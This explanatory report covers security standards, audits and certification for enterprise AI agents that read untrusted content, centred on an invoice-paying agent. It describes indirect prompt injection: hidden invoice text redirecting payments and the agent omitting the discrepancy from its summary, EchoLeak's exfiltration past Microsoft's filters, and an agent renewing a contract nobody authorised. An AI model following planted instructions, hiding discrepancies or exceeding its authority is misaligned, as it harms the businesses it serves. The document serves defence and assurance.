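# Standards and certification for enterprise AI agents that handle untrusted content

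## Why agents that read outside documents need security assurance

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to sort mail, screen job applicants, answer customers and pay bills, and much of that work involves reading things that strangers wrote. Security assurance provides evidence that an agent can do this reading safely, through written requirements, tests, audits and certificates, so that buyers, insurers and regulators don't have to rely on the vendor's word alone. The field is young, and the definition of "agent" is still loose. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, gives a working description similar to the one above: "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed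 tasks" for a user.

Untrusted content is any text, image or file the agent reads that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered, whether or not anyone suspects them. Even an invoice from a long-standing supplier is untrusted content, because a criminal may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent for accounts payable. The agent reads 10,000 supplier invoices a month, looks up each supplier in the company's database, and can send email and schedule payments. The company bought the agent so that employees would not have to read every invoice. As a result, a system that can move the company's money takes in documents from outside the company, some of which no employee has read.

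### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a continuation. When the invoice agent starts on a document, the surrounding software joins the agent's standing instructions, the task and the text of the invoice, and passes them to the model as what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". The software can add a label before the invoice saying that what follows is a supplier's document and carries no authority, but the label is more text in the same sequence. It makes the model more likely to treat the invoice as mere data but does not guarantee that it will. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the weakness to applications mixing developers' instructions with other people's data,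 with no reliable way to keep the two separate.

Older software had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study of a flaw in a Microsoft assistant, that free-form language does not allow such strict checking. For example, "Pay within 30 days to the account below" on an invoice is an instruction from an outsider, and the agent should act on it. A rule that stripped every instruction from invoices would also remove the ones the agent needs. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who has the authority to give it, which the agent cannot determine from grammar.

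In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. Some developers train their models to rank instructions by source, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a current defence along with classifiers that screen for attacks. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

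### From arrival to wrongful payment

Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reported on a campaign from early August 2026 in which criminals posing as top executives sent more than a million emails telling accounts-payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. Those emails were meant for people, but where an agent handles the mail, criminals can also write text meant for the agent.

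Suppose a manufacturer receives an emailed PDF invoice that appears to come from its packaging supplier. A person opening it would see a logo, an order number and a total, but not a passage written in white text on the white page. The program that extracts text for the agent includes the hidden passage, so the model receives it along with the line items. The passage looks like a note from the finance department giving a new account for payments to this supplier. The agent finds a different account on file but follows the note and schedules the payment to the attacker's account. It may also leave the discrepancy out of its summary for the finance team. The money goes out with the next payment run, and the company finds out weeks later, when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

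The agent used its own login, called tools it had permission to call, and paid an invoice, which is its job. Nobody broke in, and the access log would show an authorised payment.

A forged invoice that visibly lists the wrong account number can also fool an agent, just as it can fool a clerk. The agent is still trying to pay the supplier but has been deceived about a fact, whereas in an injection the attacker changes the task itself. The line between the two is blurry, but it matters to buyers because a test containing only hidden commands would not cover plain forgeries.

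### EchoLeak

The best-documented flaw of this kind in an enterprise product was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by drawing on their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs worked out how an outsider could extract internal data from it by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

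In the attack Reddy and Gujral reconstruct, an employee receives an email from the attacker worded as a normal business request. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about internal matters, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material, and the planted instructions lead Copilot to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee clicks on nothing and sees at most a broken image. The attack could expose anything Copilot could reach on the employee's behalf, which meant the employee's email and the files the employee had permission to read. Microsoft had a classifier to screen incoming text for injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a browser policy to restrict where images could come from,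 but researchers found a way past all three.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on June 11. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It is unusual for a vendor to give its own product the more severe score. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and could include some tampering with data, but the US database's analysts accepted neither point.

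EchoLeak has no known victims. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the disclosure. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, referring to the researchers' demonstration. Still, a real victim would have had very little to notice, because the planted instructions also kept Copilot from mentioning the email.

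More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers could not inspect its filters before the episode or install the repair afterwards. The vulnerability record does not give a version number for the affected product, and customers had little beyond Microsoft's statement to judge whether the repair worked.

### How often attackers try

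In the best count published in 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. Many pages with these phrases are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections among the 27,860 matches. These injections were on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000 of the addresses searched.

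Most of these injections have little to do with crime. Results from two more search services brought the collection to 15,387 injections. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt an AI reader or degrade its work, usually by making it produce garbage. Thousands more came from site owners who wanted to keep personal data or copyrighted text away from scrapers, or to unmask bots. Thirteen tried to extract secrets or confidential instructions. Payment fraud is not among the categories. The injections were also fairly weak. In the researchers' trials, models followed them at most 8 percent of the time.

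Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise may have started from a very small number. The archive also leaves out most social media.

If one document in 124,000 were hostile, the invoice agent would meet a hostile invoice about once a year. That estimate deserves very little trust. A malicious web page reaches whatever crawler happens to visit it, whereas a fraudster picks a company with money and sends the invoice there. A search for known phrases would also probably miss an email like the one in EchoLeak, which was written to resemble routine correspondence.

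Prompt injection is harder to count in email, and a careless count can be far too high. Microsoft (2026) searched mail traffic for a set of invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions to an AI. Matches rose from roughly 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. When the researchers opened a sample, they found no instructions to an AI. The senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words.

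The remaining evidence is individual sightings, some of which involved invoices by the autumn of 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had described an email with hidden text instructing the AI summarising the inbox to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details. Later that month, Sublime Security published a report on an invoice-fraud campaign that used injections aimed at email agents. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the invoices were for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers, under the names of their own founders or chief executives. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread its examples were, and both companies sell protection against this sort of email. Their reports are good evidence that criminals have started trying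 to use prompt injection for invoice fraud, but they don't reliably show how often it succeeds.

### Who builds the agent and who vouches for it

Up to three companies stand behind the invoice agent. The model developer trains the language model. The agent builder turns the model into an accounts-payable product: it writes the standing instructions, connects the supplier database and the payment system, and adds whatever filters it thinks necessary. The deployer, here the manufacturer, uses the agent in its business and decides how much money the agent may move. The Frontier Model Forum puts model developers and agent builders under one heading, but for assurance it helps to keep them apart. A builder that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, and the model's developer may have no idea that somebody has connected it to a bank account. (How the three share the loss after a wrongful payment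 is a matter of contract and law.)

Before signing, the manufacturer wants to know whether the agent will resist an attack delivered through an invoice. The builder can answer in several ways, and the terms for these answers are easy to confuse.

A standard is a published set of requirements. A control is a specific safeguard that a standard requires and an assessor can check. For the invoice agent, one control might require a named employee to approve any payment to an account that differs from the one on file. Mascellino lists human approval of payments and vendor changes among Barracuda's recommendations. In a test, testers feed the agent several hundred hostile invoices and measure the attack success rate, which is the share that end in a wrongful payment. An audit examines records and practices. The auditor might pull forty payments to changed accounts from the past six months and check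 whether each was approved.

A test and an audit of the same agent can give opposite results. If an employee approves forty requests within two seconds each, the auditor will find forty approvals even though the control has stopped nothing. If the model happens to resist the malicious instructions in every test invoice, the agent will pass the test even though somebody switched off the approval step in March.

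An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on a company's claims about its controls. A familiar example is the SOC 2 report, which technology vendors commission from accounting firms and show to customers. The vendor describes its controls, and the accounting firm gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. The report is an opinion, not a certificate, although vendors often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

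In certification, a scheme owner writes the requirements and rules, and a certification body assesses the product or company against them and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate's scope states which agent, model version, tools and data flows the assessor examined. If an invoice agent could only read invoices and draft emails when it was assessed, its certificate provides no evidence about a payment tool that the builder connected later.

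Accreditation is a formal finding by an oversight body that an assessor is competent and impartial, so it applies to the certification body, not the agent. A certification body can operate without accreditation, but then the buyer has to judge the certifier as well as the product.

These are all forms of conformity assessment, which means any procedure for showing that stated requirements are met, from third-party certification to self-declaration. The builder of the invoice agent could tick every box on its own checklist in an afternoon and truthfully say it had completed a conformity assessment.

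## What published standards and guidance require

A builder's own checklist is weak evidence that an agent is secure, so buyers look for requirements published by someone else. By December 2026, government agencies and industry groups had published plenty of documents on the security of AI agents, many of which mention attacks through outside content. Few of them contain a requirement specific enough for an auditor to judge whether an invoice-processing agent meets it.

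If a standard required an agent to withstand malicious invoices, an auditor would have to decide how many invoices to test, how sophisticated they should be, and what rate of wrongful payments counts as failure. A rule forbidding the agent to change a supplier's bank details would be easier to audit, because the auditor could quickly check the agent's permissions. But that rule is much narrower, and a company could comply with it and still pay a forged invoice.

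Standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still truthfully claim to conform to the standard.

### NIST and its change of vocabulary

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes much of the security guidance American companies follow, but it does not regulate them. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm advising clients on NIST's agent projects, notes that these are not binding regulations but that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors and purchasing departments expect, especially in finance. Voluntary guidance can therefore become an obligation in a supplier's contract.

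NIST's work on agents is published under two office names. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the language of federal agencies. The NIST office that works on agents had been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST issued in October with the National Security Agency and CISA, uses the office's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST did not change its older publications.

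The October definition of "SI agent" repeats, almost word for word, the definition of "AI agent" that NIST used in January 2026, with "SI" in place of "AI", so "SI agent" in these documents does not mean a more capable system.

The *Key Practices* are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although deployers may use them. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules, but exclude actions that an "adversarial source" directed. If an invoice agent paid a criminal because of a hidden note, the payment would not count as an incident, because the agent was following an adversarial source. A deployer that copied this definition into its own incident plan would leave out prompt injection.

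### What NIST asked, and what it heard

In January 2026 NIST was still asking developers, deployers and security researchers how they secure AI agents and how the result could be measured. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on January 8, gave indirect prompt injection as an example of an attack on a running model and cited NIST's own experiments on agent hijacking. It also asked how "the security of a particular AI agent system" could be assessed and what information would help. A certification body has to know how to make that assessment before it can certify an agent.

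NIST also asked other questions relevant to certification, including how much a safeguard's effectiveness varies with the model, the tools and the way a company deploys the agent. It asked what documentation from a model developer would help companies that build on the model, and whether disclosing some of it could create new vulnerabilities. It grouped possible safeguards into measures inside the model, restrictions on the surrounding system, and human oversight, such as approval of consequential actions. Because this was a consultation, it set no requirements that an auditor could test.

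NIST also asked for comments on agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excluded general advice on chatbots and on document-retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. The invoice agent clearly falls within this scope, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, as the EchoLeak researchers found it, probably would not have. Later standards may adopt the same scope, which would leave out assistants that only read and answer but can still leak data.

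*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), NIST's overview of the comments, reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that concern about them is holding back adoption. Commenters thought established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards.

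The most common recommendation in the filings was that NIST add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks rather than create a new regime, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this view. Companies that already follow NIST's frameworks would find an extension cheaper than a new standard, which may explain some of the agreement.

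The filers agreed that indirect prompt injection was the top threat, and they did not think that defences inside the model were enough. The Technology Policy Institute lists Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike among those who also argued for deterministic safeguards, which behave the same way whatever the model outputs. For example, a payment system could refuse any account not already on file. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, but the argument is a good one regardless. Fixed rules are also easier to audit, because an auditor can verify one by trying to break it a few times, whereas a model's good behaviour in testing is only a sample of how it might behave.

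The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, warned NIST against certifying components one at a time, because agents that each comply with the rules can still cause harm when they interact. A framework that assesses only components would certify the whole system as secure. For example, a company might use one agent to read and summarize invoices and another to pay whatever the summaries list. Each could pass its own assessment, since the first has no payment tool and the second never sees an outside document. Yet a hidden instruction in an invoice could still end up in the summary and lead to a payment.

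NIST announced its programme before it had finished collecting these comments. CAISI set out three lines of work in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* on February 17, 2026: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI promised guidelines "in the months ahead", but the announcement contained no requirements. Pillsbury expected the initiative's output to include methods for testing and assurance. The initiative's name invites misunderstanding, because vendors can take part even though there is no standard for them to meet.

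### Control overlays without an agent draft

Among NIST's projects, a set of control overlays is the most likely to give auditors something to test. The overlays build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, which US federal agencies must use for their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. According to NIST, an overlay's writers select the relevant controls, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open.

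The catalogue's control on input validation, for example, requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid but lets the organisation specify which inputs. An overlay for agents could specify every email, attachment and web page that reaches the model, and require the check to cover text a human reader wouldn't see. An auditor could then send the invoice agent a PDF containing white text on a white page and look in the log for the check. NIST already publishes assessment procedures for the catalogue's controls, so the auditor would not have to invent the method.

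No such wording exists in a public draft. NIST released a concept paper for the overlays on August 14, 2025 and planned to issue drafts one use case at a time, with the first due early in the fiscal year that began that October. What came out, on January 8, 2026, was an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind of system that screens CVs or loan applications. The current project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases". The main recent change is the name. On October 20, 2026 the project went from COSAiS, for "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", to COSIS. (The new name brings a small trap for auditors: in the SP 800-53 catalogue, "SI" already stands for System and Information Integrity, the family of controls that includes input validation.)

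The single-agent overlay would cover products such as enterprise copilots and coding assistants, according to the outlet DHInsights, so it would presumably cover an invoice agent too. Even a finished overlay would be optional, because NIST tells organisations they may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A buyer would therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim that it "follows COSIS" unless the vendor listed the controls it had adopted. The claim would mean even less in December 2026, because there is no agent overlay to follow.

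### A vocabulary for attacks, and work on identity

Auditors and testers also need to define terms the same way. If a builder claims to have tested for "prompt injection", the buyer will want to know whether the tests covered indirect injection or only direct injection.

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), already separated direct from indirect prompt injection and covered the security of agents. NIST released an initial public draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. In its bulletin, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them. The draft has a separate index of agentic attacks, so readers can refer to a specific entry.

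Hamin and four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which presents its taxonomy as a common language to inform other standards and practice guides. The taxonomy gives builders no requirements to comply with, but an auditor could use the index to check coverage by asking the builder of the invoice agent to mark which listed attacks its tests included and to justify the gaps. A complete set of ticks would show that the builder had tried every kind of attack at least once, but not how hard the builder tried or how often the attacks succeeded.

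NIST's identity work deals with who an agent is and what it may do. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and took comments until April 2, 2026. Pillsbury reports that the work may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents that use databases and other company systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), dated October 27, is the second post in a NIST blog series on the subject. Both documents are early steps, and neither is a standard.

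Identity management offers limited protection against prompt injection, because credentials don't show whose instruction an agent is following. The hijacked invoice agent's credentials were genuine, so a system that checked them would have let the payment through. Good identity management does let a company give an agent fewer powers than the employee it works for, and it lets an investigator establish afterwards which agent acted. An auditor can check for both.

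### The UK code and its "shalls"

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on January 31, 2025, contains requirements, unlike NIST's agent documents. Its thirteen principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The code is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it has to meet every provision that uses the word "shall", which the code defines as "a requirement for the voluntary Code".

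The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but the provisions never use the term. The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks specific to AI (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference), all of which concern training data. An auditor therefore has to work out which general provisions apply to an attack such as hidden text in an invoice.

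Provision 2.2 of the code requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The government can't have meant this literally, because provision 3.4 accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. No known defence is complete, so no agent that reads outside documents could meet a literal requirement. Compliance is therefore a matter of degree, and the code gives no figure for how much resistance is enough.

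Provision 5.4.1 requires "checks and sanitisation" of data and inputs "when designing the model", and again when the company revises the model in response to feedback or continuous learning. The glossary defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data and inputs to remove, among other things, malicious content. A filter that strips invisible text from invoices would fit that definition well, but invoices also arrive every day between design and revision. A vendor could argue that the provision covers only the data used to build and test the model, and an auditor who disagreed would have to rely on the provision's purpose rather than its wording.

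Provision 2.6 is the most useful one for the invoice agent, although it doesn't mention attacks. It requires that an AI system that interacts with other systems have only the permissions it needs to function, and that the company assess the risk of granting them. An auditor can list the agent's permissions, ask which function needs each one, and request the risk assessment. If the agent's job is to pay existing suppliers but it can also create new ones, it doesn't meet the requirement. Restricting permissions limits the damage from an injection, but it would not stop every wrongful payment, because the agent still has to be able to make payments.

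If a company relies on human oversight to control a risk, provision 4.3 requires it to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight reduce that risk. An auditor who finds forty payment approvals that took two seconds each could cite this provision and ask how the company verified that the approvals reduced the risk.

The code requires developers to test a system before releasing it and operators (its term for deployers) to test it before putting it to use. It sets no minimum for this testing, so a manufacturer that tried five hostile invoices would comply. The code recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and sharing the developer's findings with the operator. A builder could therefore keep its test results from the manufacturer and still meet every requirement. However, provision 3.2 requires developers to tell operators about AI security threats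 they cannot resolve. Since nobody has fully resolved indirect prompt injection, a builder that follows the code has to disclose it.

The code also defines "Developers" as including anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, so the term covers both the model developer and the agent builder. When the code requires "Developers" to do something, an auditor may find each company saying the other is responsible. Other duties are easier to check. The code requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and operators to log what the system and its users do. An auditor can read the policy and ask for the logs.

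The government wrote the code partly as a basis for an international standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published the specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and followed it with a European Standard, EN 304 223. International standing makes the text easier to cite in a contract but does not by itself make it a harmonised standard under EU law. The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's risks in advance by restricting its tools and its access to other systems.

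### The AI Controls Matrix and its instructions to auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has gone further than any of these governments in telling auditors what to do. Its AI Controls Matrix is a voluntary catalogue of controls for AI services. The association's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, released on June 22, 2026, pairs each control with steps for the auditor. An application provider is a company that builds a product on top of a model, in this case the agent builder.

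A control can be as short as AIS-11, which reads in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The audit steps turn this into specific checks, any of which a builder could fail on plain evidence. The auditor asks for a list of the agent's roles, the actions it may take and the interfaces it may call, then checks that a technical measure enforces the list, such as an isolated environment or a filter between the agent and other systems. The auditor also looks through the logs for tool calls that nobody approved and checks that violations lead to an investigation. In sensitive areas, the auditor considers whether users can override the agent or confirm its actions step by step.

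Another control, AIS-13, requires the builder to run tools and plugins in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them away from critical systems and data. As in a conventional financial audit, the auditor obtains an inventory of every tool and plugin, checks it against product documentation and partnership agreements for omissions, sorts the entries by risk and inspects a sample. For each sampled entry, the auditor examines the isolation, the limits on network access and the reports of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. These checks would catch a forgotten plugin with far too much access, but they would do little about the hijacked payment, because the invoice agent is supposed to have access to the payment system.

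Two controls deal more directly with hostile input. AIS-09 requires the builder to validate, filter or block input that contains adversarial patterns, in line with its own policies and the law. The auditor confirms that the filters cover attacks in several languages and in media other than text. The auditor also confirms that the builder keeps the filters up to date and periodically runs red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from system instructions.

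AIS-15 describes exactly what indirect prompt injection exploits. Its steps direct the auditor to look for markers around the user's text, structured formats such as JSON, separate roles for system and user messages, and system instructions stored apart from user input. These are easy to verify, but markers and formats are only labels, which a model can fail to follow. The difference between a mechanism and its result matters most here because the auditor can confirm that the builder added the labels without learning how often the model follows them.

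The steps also cover user input more thoroughly than content from outsiders. Under AIS-11, the auditor checks for defences that stop people from reprogramming the agent "through user inputs". Most of the detailed steps under AIS-15 concern the boundary between what a user types and what the builder wrote. In the invoice case, the user is an honest employee and the hostile text comes from a document. The Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, and a good auditor would extend the checks to attachments and retrieved email. An auditor who follows the steps literally might pass an agent that screens everything staff type but doesn't screen invoices.

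The EchoLeak attack worked on Copilot even though Copilot already had the kind of input screening that AIS-09 calls for and the kind of output check that AIS-10 requires. An auditor who only confirmed that both controls were in place would have missed the weakness. The matrix also calls for evidence that controls are effective, through red-team reports and regular reviews, so an audit might have found the weakness if the red team had thought of the same technique.

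None of these controls sets a maximum attack success rate. AIS-05 requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems and new versions, and the auditor confirms that the tests include prompt injection and data leaks through the model's output. The builder chooses the criteria, so one builder might require that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, another might accept one in ten, and both could satisfy the control. A buyer comparing two audited agents would need to see the criteria as well as the audit result.

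Control A&A-02 requires independent audits at least once a year. If the builder presents a SOC 2 report or a similar document, the auditor must check whether its scope included risks specific to AI. Buyers can make the same check themselves. A report that covers only the builder's servers and staff accounts provides no evidence about what the agent does with an invoice.

The Alliance also refers auditors to lists published by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, for several controls. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. Its separate list for agentic applications starts with "agent goal hijack", the broader case in which an attacker changes the agent's objective. Security teams use the lists widely because they are short and free. The lists describe risks and suggest remedies but don't define what counts as passing. If a vendor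 advertises "alignment with the OWASP Top 10", the buyer knows which risks the vendor considered but still has to ask what it did about them.

*Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, adds another set of controls and a checklist of secure default settings. There are now so many catalogues that a builder can pick the one that best suits its product. So a buyer does better to list in the contract the controls it wants and the evidence it expects for each than to ask whether the agent "meets industry standards".

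### The documents compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It leaves out AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying agents themselves.

| Document | Status | Treatment of untrusted content | Does anyone certify against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST request for information, January 2026 | Closed consultation | Names indirect prompt injection and asks how to assess a particular agent | No; it contains questions only |
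| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | Programme of work, voluntary | Plans research on agent security; sets no requirement | No |
| NIST control overlays for agents (COSIS, formerly COSAiS) | Proposed; no public draft for agents | None yet | No |
| Hamin and co-authors' attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102, November 2026 | Draft; comments due December 18 | Classifies attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations | No; it supplies vocabulary |
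| Booth and colleagues' posts and the NIST concept paper on agent identity | Early work, voluntary | Addresses who the agent is and what it may do | No |
| UK government code, January 2025 | Published, voluntary; basis of an ETSI standard | Names indirect prompt injection in the introduction; requires resistance to attacks, input checks and minimal permissions | The code creates no certificate |
| OWASP lists for language-model and agentic applications | Published, voluntary | Put prompt injection and goal hijack first | No; they are lists of risks |
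| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix v1.1, with auditing guidelines of June 2026 | Published, voluntary | Requires input filtering, agent boundaries, sandboxing and separation of instructions from data | The Alliance's STAR for AI assurance programme uses the matrix |

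## Protections an assessor can check in the agent's design

How much an assessor can establish about a protection depends on whether ordinary software or a model provides it. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the deterministic safeguards that several commenters urged on NIST, so an assessor can read the rules and find out who can change them. Other protections, which the Frontier Model Forum calls probabilistic, depend on a model's behaviour. Either the agent's own model has learned to ignore planted instructions, or a second model screens incoming documents. An assessor can only test these protections by attacking them many times and counting the failures. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate security chiefs, advises companies never to rely on a model's advice alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

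### Training and filters

When a model is trained to resist injection, an assessor has almost nothing to inspect, because nobody can tell from the model's billions of parameters how it will treat a particular invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data inside a model's context as an open research problem, including the question of how to define that separation precisely. A filter gives the assessor slightly more to inspect. The assessor can confirm that it is switched on and that every attachment passes through it, but neither check shows how many attacks it misses.

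A test gives an estimate with a margin of error. If none of 300 hostile invoices succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes, and a real attacker may use a different kind of attack. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that 99 percent is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the other 1 percent.

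Filters also block legitimate tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adding a filter called PIGuard to an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which outside content includes instructions they need, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. With one widely used filter, each of the four models compared completed less than 2 percent of the tasks. Invoices also contain many legitimate instructions, so a buyer should ask what share of genuine invoices the filter blocks.

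### Permissions, sandboxes and allow-lists

The UK code's rule on minimal permissions reflects a principle called least privilege. To enforce it, the company gives the agent its own account in each system, and the system checks that account's permissions at every request. If the invoice agent can read supplier records but not edit them, a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details will fail even if the agent follows it.

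To verify this, an assessor would want a list of permissions exported from the supplier database and the payment system, since the builder's own description may be out of date. The assessor can then try to edit a test supplier using the agent's credentials. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for the task at hand. The assessor can check this by trying to reuse an old one. OpenAI also warns that a read-only connector may gain write access after an update.

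Permissions don't show what an action is for. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The agent may be allowed to pay the vendor that amount, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

If an attacker gets the invoice agent to run code, a sandbox can keep that code away from the payroll files on the same server, but even a good sandbox leaves the approved route to the payment system open. The assessor reads the configuration, then tries from inside the sandbox to open a forbidden file and contact an outside server. A harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, does not isolate anything by itself, so the builder needs to show more than a harness.

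An allow-list limits an agent to the tools or destinations on the list. The most valuable one for the invoice agent is the list of supplier accounts on file, which would stop the hidden note from working. A similar list of email recipients would make it harder to send supplier data to a stranger.

If the agent's own software checks the account against the list, a second route to the payment system may bypass the check, so OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. An assessor can test the control without the model by using the agent's credentials to send the payment system a request to pay an unlisted account. The assessor also needs to know who can add an account to the list and how they verify it, because a criminal could get an account listed by persuading a clerk over the phone to change a supplier's details.

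These checks show the settings on the day of the assessment. The assessor needs logs to check the preceding months. Under OpenAI's minimum, the logs should record who started each task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approval, and the result. If somebody switched the account check off in March, the logs should show payments going through without it.

### Limiting the size of a loss

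A wrong payment can pass every check on permissions and destinations, so companies also cap what an agent can pay. What they cap makes a measurable difference. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker-controlled agent that has four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company has approved an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and it allows at most one of the four payments to be switched to its alternative. The company then decides to switch the 12-unit payment, but the payment system cannot verify that decision before the payments are due.

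If the system caps the total amount sent to alternative recipients, the cap must be at least 12 to allow the legitimate switch. The attacker can then misdirect all 24 units by sending 12 to the outdated recipient and 4 to each of the three wrong alternatives. If the system instead allows only one payment to an alternative, the attacker can misdirect 16 units, with 12 going to the outdated recipient and 4 to one wrong alternative.

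No rule could lower that figure without blocking a plan the company had approved. The attacker could carry out the approved plan that switches one of the 4-unit payments, and the payment system has no information showing that this is the wrong plan. In general, if the company allows *q* switches and each alternative is for the same amount as the original, the worst loss under the count limit is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments (or of all of them, if there are fewer). The improvement over an amount cap is usually modest. It was between 10 and 17 percent in simulated batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change.

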